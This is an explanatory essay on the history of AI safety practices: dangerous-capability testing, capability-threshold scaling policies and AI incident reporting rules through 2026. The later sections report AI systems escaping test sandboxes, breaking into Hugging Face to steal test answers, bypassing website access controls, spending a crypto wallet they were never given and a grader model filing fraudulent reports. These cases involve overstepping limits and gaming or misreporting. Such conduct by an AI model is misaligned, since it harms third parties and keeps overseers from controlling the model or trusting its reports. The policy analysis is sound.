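| Yoshua Bengio | Co-wrote the May 2023 paper, advised Britain's taskforce and chaired a group that drafted the EU's code |

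Five of the May 2023 paper's authors had worked together on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report that influenced GPT-2's release. Six had contributed to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report that recommended red-teaming and outside audits of AI developers. Barnes was also an author of the 2020 report.

The funding also came from overlapping sources. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made grants to ARC and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where two of the May paper's authors worked. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz personally invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, sat on OpenAI's board and later advised ARC Evals.

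None of this is sinister, and some of it may result from shared concerns rather than cause them. But for autonomous replication, the evidence shows an actual common source, not just the opportunity for one. ARC Evals designed a test, and two competing developers let it run that test on their models within months of each other.

Common pressure still mattered. GPT-2 plainly couldn't run a server, so nobody needed to test whether it could. As models improved, anyone responsible for them had more reason to check what they could do, and makers of drugs, cars and airliners already tested their products before selling them. If ARC Evals had never existed, developers would very probably have tested for hacking and weapons anyway, perhaps a year or two later, but they would have been much less likely to make self-replication one of their main tests.

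The clearest evidence for pressure comes from an administration that had rejected the earlier approach. President Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that plans for a new order on AI and cybersecurity followed, even though Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared the text would slow American companies down, then signed an order on 2 June. Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had belatedly discovered a need to redo what it had dismantled. Officials already knew about testing before release, so they did not originate the idea independently, but a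 new capability had persuaded them even though they had little sympathy for the idea's earlier supporters.

### Testing in late 2026

The June order (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

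Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration finalised the details in August, a few weeks after AI agents had breached several companies. The administration did not publish them. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. This secrecy weakens a safeguard meant partly to reassure people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should have to accept the outputs of such systems out of faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

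On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and then an external auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The accord seems to draw as much on corporate finance as on ARC Evals, since American public companies have long used a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and an audit committee.

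It also says that models should not get into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. These tests had caused harm, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that badly managed tests could.

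The accord is voluntary too, although Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have board committees review their compliance by the January date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

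## Policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, 2023–2026

A dangerous capability evaluation can show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it. A capability-threshold policy settles this in advance with a published rule that a model reaching a stated level of capability requires stated protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published such policies within eight months, and sixteen companies then promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. Most of this came from one proposal rather than from independent discovery. A few people worked out the proposal in early 2023 and then took it to companies and governments.

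### From a test result to a required protection

The proposal came from METR, which was still called ARC Evals when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. In September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out five things that a good policy should cover:

- Limits: which signs of dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models.
- Protections: which security measures and restrictions on use the developer needs to contain the risk.
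- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs in time.
- Response: what the developer will do if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including whether it will pause.
- Accountability: how staff and outsiders can check that the developer keeps its promises, and how it may change them.

Anthropic's (2023) policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. An ASL-3 model needed security that made theft by criminals and terrorists unlikely, and defences against misuse that had survived intensive testing by experts. If Anthropic could not provide these, it would pause training or delay release.

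In May 2025 Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low, and it switched on the ASL-3 protections. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January to work on the policy, describes the measures in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Programs called classifiers guarded against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy a one-terabyte model. For accountability, the company wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard.

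Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but had not shown this. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Developers test a model only at intervals as they scale it up, so the warning threshold has to be well below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for tests each time a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grew fourfold. The threshold was meant to be a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model just below that threshold could then grow fourfold before its next test and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

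### Eight months of similar announcements

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR published its post a week later. On 26 October OpenAI announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, which it released on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the company planned to discuss the framework there. The Frontier Model Forum reports that sixteen companies formally committed at Seoul to developing and publishing their own frameworks.

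METR, then called ARC Evals, was the first to propose a policy of this kind, although Anthropic published the first such policy of its own before METR published its account of the idea. Anthropic's announcement recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach, and the policy itself names Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, as one of the framework's developers.

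The summits help explain the timing. OpenAI made its October announcement in an update for the Bletchley Park summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit. Governments were asking companies what they would do about dangerous models, and the summits gave the companies deadlines for answering. But this common pressure does not explain why their answers were so similar.

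### The people who pitched the idea

Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he "collaborated with METR to develop and pitch the basic idea". Chris Painter, METR's policy director, dates METR's formulation to early that year, months before any company published a policy. METR's post predicted that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

Accounts differ slightly on who should get the credit. In its post, METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanks Karnofsky and Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky later described his own part as larger. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) attributes the idea to METR and mentions Christiano as one of the advisers who gave some input. METR's post is probably the best guide, since METR wrote it at the time and gave the main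 credit to someone else.

METR's post also shows how widely the idea had spread by the end of September. METR says it had been consulting with several parties, and a footnote cites discussions of responsible scaling in a California state senator's press release, a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's science minister, and Anthropic's announcement. The footnote implies that the senator, Donelan and Anthropic were among the parties METR had consulted. This makes a common source much more likely, although all three could have been reacting to public worry about AI.

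The British government then passed the idea on under a new name, "responsible capability scaling", which it included in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of practices for leading developers. Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, explaining that it had published its own policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. Google DeepMind used the British name in 2024, even when it thanked METR for its expertise. The added word "capability" is a small sign that some of the idea reached the company through the government.

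### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked out themselves

OpenAI has the best claim to some independence. In its October update, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. Neither company could deploy a model above a certain capability threshold without the board's approval, and the board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI was therefore using a threshold at about the time METR was formulating its proposal, and there is no evidence that it got the idea from METR. But the board was a precursor of the later policies rather than an early example of one, because it decided only about deployment, not training, and OpenAI had not published the threshold or the associated protections.

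OpenAI said it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. METR and Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include such improvements, so OpenAI was objecting to the word more than to the policy.

OpenAI also acknowledged the earlier proposal. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognises other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and links to METR's post. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR". Anthropic had credited METR too, though OpenAI may have found it easier to credit a non-profit than a competitor.

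Google DeepMind acknowledged more sources, citing the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework also built on the company's own research into testing models.

The contents show more clearly what each company added.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
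|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, starting with biological weapons; autonomous replication | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; hacking; automated AI research |
| Grading | One safety level for the whole model | Four grades for each risk, from low to critical | Seven "critical capability levels" across the four risks |
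| A threshold for weapons | Substantially more risk than search engines and textbooks create | "High": people with basic training in a relevant field could create a threat | Significant help for a non-expert in developing a known biological threat |
| If protections are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | No deployment above "medium", no further development above "high" | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols |
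| Growth in effective compute between tests | Fourfold | Twofold | Sixfold |

All three policies cover weapons and a model's ability to copy itself, and all three separate the security of a model from the rules for releasing it. The shared concern with self-replication again suggests the influence of ARC Evals, which Anthropic consulted, along with Christiano, when it developed its test for this ability. The companies disagreed, however, about how soon to act. Under Anthropic's test, a model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of relevant tasks. OpenAI reserved its highest grade for a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild". Google DeepMind set its threshold at a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

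*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated each capability separately, whereas Anthropic used broader levels. METR's examples had also matched particular capabilities with particular protections. The two later policies are closer on this point to METR's proposal than to Anthropic's version of it, but separate ratings are such an obvious choice that the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

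Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. It designed its alarms to go off by the time a model was that far from a threshold. Anthropic had also used a sixfold margin and a three-month interval. Three months is a natural choice, but a sixfold margin is less so, and Google DeepMind probably took it from Anthropic's policy, which it cited. Because Google DeepMind's margin was no larger than the growth it allowed between tests, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm could reach the threshold by the next test.

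Persuasion was OpenAI's own addition. The company had worried about machine-written propaganda since GPT-2, and it graded a model "high" if it was as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country. It also graded each model twice, before and after adding protections, so that it could release a dangerous model if the protections brought the risk down to "medium". Security specialists rate software flaws with the same four grades OpenAI used (low, medium, high and critical), though OpenAI did not mention a source for its scale.

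Google DeepMind gave automated AI research its own category. A model would reach one threshold if it could greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms. METR had mentioned this danger in passing, and OpenAI had treated it as part of autonomy. Painter later came to think this danger mattered more than self-replication, because nobody can confidently say what a model cannot do if it can improve itself.

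Google DeepMind's first framework was also the least complete. It listed dangerous capabilities and levels of protection but left the company to match them later. The May 2024 version therefore barely meets a strict definition of a capability-threshold policy, which requires stated protections for a stated capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security levels for particular thresholds, using a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Painter says RAND's report on protecting models from theft influenced many companies' policies, which makes it another common source.

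### Anthropic, METR or Christiano?

The usual accounts credit Anthropic, METR or particular individuals, and each is right about a different step. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to publish a full policy and bind itself to it. This was a greater commitment than proposing one, and it probably made it harder for competitors to refuse. METR made the general proposal and came up with the name. METR itself has said that much of the content came from Christiano, and Karnofsky helped persuade others to adopt it.

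Conditional limits predate the work of all these people. American laboratories already followed four biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes, and Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on them. Anyone who worked on biological weapons would probably have known this system, so companies could have arrived at similar policies without METR.

The biosafety analogy fails at the upper levels because the strictest laboratories handle microbes that already exist, while Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the levels up to ASL-3 in 2023, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

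The best explanation for the three policies is a common source, METR, along with some influence from Anthropic on the later two. OpenAI's board with Microsoft suggests that at least one developer would have had some kind of threshold anyway. Without METR, though, that threshold might have stayed private and covered only releases.

### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough, which many readers had considered the central commitment. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards this as the biggest change. The old rules for dangerous models became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a Roadmap of the protections it intends to build and Risk Reports on all its models, including those it uses only internally, and is moving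 towards outside review of the reports.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. Defences against people who try to trick a model into helping with weapons depended on many departments, and he believes Anthropic would not have made them as strong without a public target. But people at the company generally understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by governments, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this within two years. RAND had concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible, so Anthropic might have had to stop for years while its competitors continued.

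Karnofsky also admits that the promise distorted the company's judgement of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could badly damage Anthropic, so the company was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He does not think it made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. This is a good argument against the old rule, though it also suggests that the rule might have failed when it was most needed.

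The obvious objection is that a company with this much discretion could choose to do nothing. Karnofsky concedes that the new policy does not force anyone to write a good report or an ambitious roadmap. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' documents and embarrass the companies that fall behind. He also doubts that any frontier developer would have paused by itself for long, and would rather regulators knew this. His argument deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer, but he is defending a change he spent about a year pushing for.

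METR anticipated part of the problem in its 2023 proposal, which allowed a developer to continue if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this approach relied on tests revealing danger more clearly than they do. A company can spend a long time unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous, and raising an alarm during that time would probably persuade few people.

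Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction before Anthropic did. Its 2025 framework lets the company consider that a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker protections, since releasing its own would then add little risk. Anthropic had expressly ruled out this reasoning in 2023 to avoid a race to the bottom. There is no sign that Anthropic copied Google DeepMind. Both companies faced the same competition and had read METR's proposal.

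### Twelve published policies and two sets of rules

By early 2025 up to 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, according to Painter, and some were still publishing their policies the week he spoke. The Frontier Model Forum later counted twelve major developers that had published a policy. METR keeps an index of the policies and in 2024 published a comparison of what three of them had in common. It also advises many companies on writing theirs, so the number of similar policies is weak evidence of how many companies would have thought of the idea alone.

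California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for the AI Act agree to write a Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both sets of rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

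These rules have made the policies more alike. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from its main categories and concentrates on three areas of risk, including biological and chemical weapons and hacking. But the European code lists harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's legal framework covers it, although the company considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand. The legal framework also covers smaller disasters than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which was about events that might kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

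METR has since borrowed from the rules that its own proposal helped inspire. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies. METR released the template into the public domain, so a developer can copy it word for word without crediting anyone.

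## Reporting AI incidents, 2019–2026

Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong, unlike capability-threshold policies, which cover dangers a developer has foreseen. Reports can be used to help others avoid the same failure or to hold someone responsible for it. The term covers three practices: researchers and volunteers keep public collections of AI failures, developers share information privately with one another, and some laws require companies to report serious cases to an authority. The first two collections probably began independently, as did the first legal duties, although most of the people behind them borrowed from older industries. The later American state laws share a definition word for word.

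### Public collections

Charlie Pownall, a communications consultant, started the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in June 2019. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it began as a private project on AI's risks to reputations and later became a public resource. Anyone can propose a case through AIAAIC's online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against published criteria. They are especially interested in cases where a system caused demonstrable harm, or where secrecy about it contributed to a controversy.

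The AI Incident Database followed in November 2020. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, set it up with the Partnership on AI. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies keep making the same mistakes because they have no collective memory of failures, whereas mature industries such as aviation record theirs. The Partnership on AI's announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, gave three examples: a trading algorithm that caused a stock-market crash in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a facial recognition system that led to a wrongful arrest in 2019. The database launched with more than 1,000 reports, mostly news articles, and several reports can describe the same incident.

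The AI Incident Database and Pownall's collection probably started independently. McGregor's group knew of Pownall's collection, which appears in the database's *Related Work*, but this does not show that they got the idea from it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) refers to seven years of work, which would put the database's start in about 2017, two years before Pownall's. The editors are claiming their own priority here, so the date needs support. A report of April 2020 gives some, as it mentions that volunteers and contractors had already built a pilot. The purposes also differed, since Pownall was studying reputations and McGregor wanted to prevent accidents.

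The OECD's monitor came after both. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), an OECD expert group launched it in 2023 to search the web for news about AI incidents and classify them. Software writes at least some of the explanations for these classifications. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) carries an "AI generated" label and classifies the event as an incident because the harm had occurred. By 2023 the idea of a public collection was well known, so the monitor is most likely a case of diffusion, with automated searching as the OECD's own addition.

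Reporting to these collections is voluntary and has no deadlines. The entries are public and have no legal consequences. Wei and Heim think the collections are a good start but often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that know what happened. A collection built from news also misses failures that no journalist hears about.

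### Sharing among developers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the April 2020 report that also recommended red-teaming, proposed that developers share AI failures themselves. It explains that they seldom do because the company that shares a failure gets the bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits.

Suppose that a company loses 10 by publishing a failure, and each of its five competitors saves 4 by reading the report. If all six companies publish one failure each, each loses 10 and saves 20. They would all be better off with an agreement to share, but each would do better still by reading the others' reports and keeping quiet about its own failures.

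The paper suggested hiding the identity of the organisation that shared an incident, and acknowledged that sharing alone cannot prove that a company has disclosed everything. It cited Microsoft's account of what went wrong with its chatbot Tay as an earlier example of sharing.

The report cited the AI Incident Database, which was still under construction, so it did not originate incident sharing independently of the database. One co-author, Jingying Yang, worked at the Partnership on AI. Another, Helen Toner of the policy centre CSET, later advised the database's editors, who thanked her in their 2024 paper.

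In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum formally agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders do not see what they exchange, and no regulator enforces the agreement. The G7 countries' voluntary reporting framework includes a question about whether companies use incident reports from other organisations, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

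### The first legal duties

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, would have required companies that provide high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report serious incidents to national regulators within 15 days. On 29 June that year, the American road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had one day to report the worst crashes, such as those in which someone went to hospital. NHTSA publishes much of the information and can use it to investigate defects and seek recalls. In 2025 it extended the one-day deadline to five days.

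The reporting duties in the NHTSA order and the European draft appeared ten weeks apart, but they are unlikely to have a common origin because they work so differently and grew out of separate bodies of law. Under the NHTSA order, a company had to report a serious crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system was to blame. The European draft required a report only if there was a link between the AI system and the harm. NHTSA used its existing powers over vehicle defects after several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, while the European Commission was extending its product safety rules.

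China took a third approach. Wei and Heim describe an August 2023 regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Providers may therefore have to report content that harmed nobody, such as a political joke. This reporting duty is closer to China's older controls on online content than to accident reporting. Chinese companies also have to report serious cybersecurity incidents of any kind, and since November 2025 operators of critical infrastructure have had as little as one hour to do so.

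### Aviation, medicine and software flaws

The people who built these systems borrowed from at least three older ones.

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. McGregor cited aviation as a model, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) confirms that it inspired the database's goal.

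Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries involving their products to a regulator, which can take a product off the market. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices normally gives them 15 days to report, but 10 after a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The final AI Act also allows 15 days for incidents with high-risk systems, 10 after a death and two for the most disruptive incidents. Because all three limits match and apply to such similar events, legislators very probably based them on the earlier regulation.

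Since 1999, a shared catalogue has given each publicly known software security flaw a number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. The AI Incident Database's website mentions databases in aviation and computer security, and a separate AI Vulnerability Database applies the idea of a shared catalogue to flaws in AI systems.

Wei and Heim studied older incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. They found that few systems work well both for learning safety lessons and for punishing those responsible, because people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them. They therefore suggest a separate system for each purpose. Having several systems can also catch more incidents. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% reached the regulator's records. Most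 reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed.

Several actors can arguably originate a safeguard independently even if they all borrow from the same old model. Aviation's reporting system had been public for more than forty years, so anyone could copy it without knowing that others had. Those who did still had to recognize that AI failures were becoming common enough to record, and several people recognized this separately. A stricter standard for independence would exclude almost every discovery, including calculus, since Newton and Leibniz built on much of the same earlier mathematics.

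The opposing argument is that people in aviation had already worked out why pilots hid their mistakes and how to persuade them to stop, so McGregor could start from their answer. On this view aviation's system is a common source, and by Galton's reasoning ten organisations that copied it would count as one case.

These arguments concern different achievements. Incident reporting came from outside AI, but several people separately thought of using it for AI. The best evidence that they did so separately is that they drew on different fields. McGregor looked to aviation, the Commission to medical devices, NHTSA to its own work on vehicle defects, and Pownall apparently to none of these. If they had all cited aviation, it would be more likely that they got the idea from one influential article or conversation.

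### Rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the final AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty is separate from the one for high-risk systems, which does not cover the developer of a general-purpose model as such. DLA Piper (2025) lists as serious a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days for the companies that sign it.

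In 2024, before California passed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) that new provisions of SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
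|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers, to national regulators | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably not until December 2027 for most systems |
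| California | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers, to a state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |
| China | Providers of generative AI, to the authorities | Illegal content | None stated | Yes, since August 2023 |

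The start date of the reporting duty for high-risk systems is uncertain because the EU has postponed many related rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start of a related duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The reporting duty depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so it can have little effect until those apply.

The reporting deadlines in Europe and California look similar, but the incidents that trigger them differ a great deal. If a chatbot's medical advice led to one person's death, the developer would probably have to report it in Europe, where an indirect link can be enough. Latham & Watkins cite an example from the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, in which an AI system misreads a medical test and harm follows only after a doctor acts on the result. The same death would probably not have to be reported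 in California, because the law there covers only deaths from specific causes, such as a loss of control over a model. If criminals steal a model but nobody is hurt, the European code gives the developer five days to report it, while California requires no report.

Few people see the reports. European reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and California exempts its reports from public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025). California's legislators and governor can see them, but companies may first remove what they call trade secrets. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary that also covers incidents reported by the public.

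In Europe, the Commission can investigate a company and fine it up to 3% of its annual sales for breaking the rules, but reporting an incident is not in itself an admission of fault. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code states this explicitly to remove one reason for staying silent. Hennis also notes that, under the code, companies are to consider near misses when they reassess risks, although they need not report them. This makes the code closer to aviation's approach than the AI Act is.

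### Shared wording and shared advisers

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition has four categories, one of which has many qualifications about models that deceive their developers, so three legislatures could not have written it separately. California passed it first, so it spread from there to the other two states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that her state's law built on California's.

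New York seems to have taken its deadline from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and then added a definition from California's successful bill. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours from when they learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred, and New York's original bill used nearly the same words. California later moved to 15 days, which is also the longest deadline in the European code. But American drug companies have long had 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects, so that number is poor evidence of European influence.

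There are better signs of contact between Europe and California. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a lead writer of the report by Newsom's experts and helped lead work on the European code's transparency chapter. Marta Ziosi helped lead another part of the code, then co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Her co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's experts, and the title repeats a phrase those experts had used. The same people were advising both governments by 2025, so the two duties are not independent, even though their triggers differ.

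Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Commission also wants its approach to fit with the OECD's public incident monitor. That could eventually make national statistics comparable, but it also means later definitions will be less independent than the first ones.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an incident occurred that the laws' drafters had not expected. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

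Arnold and Llerena concluded that American state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The models had evaded OpenAI's controls, but it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone or had simply used every available means to solve the task. Showing a material increase in risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

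They also found this circular, because a regulator needs information to judge whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe, but the duty to provide it applies only once someone has established both. They would require reports of anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or a security failure, even if no one was hurt.

Wiener accepted part of this criticism, calling the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

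European law was more likely to apply, although lawyers disagree. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. The main objection is that the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Act also exempts research.

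### Why OpenAI published 19 cases

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In a third case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them only months later.

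Law does not explain why OpenAI published them. European law requires a report to regulators, not publication. OpenAI filed such a report about a German wiki that its agents had filled with messages, although no measurable harm was known, but it filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events.

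OpenAI says it chose to publish its safety incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework for disclosure and that "we're taking this step voluntarily". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure that the company announced on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. The teams publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that involve other organisations can take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior managers, so OpenAI still makes the final decision.

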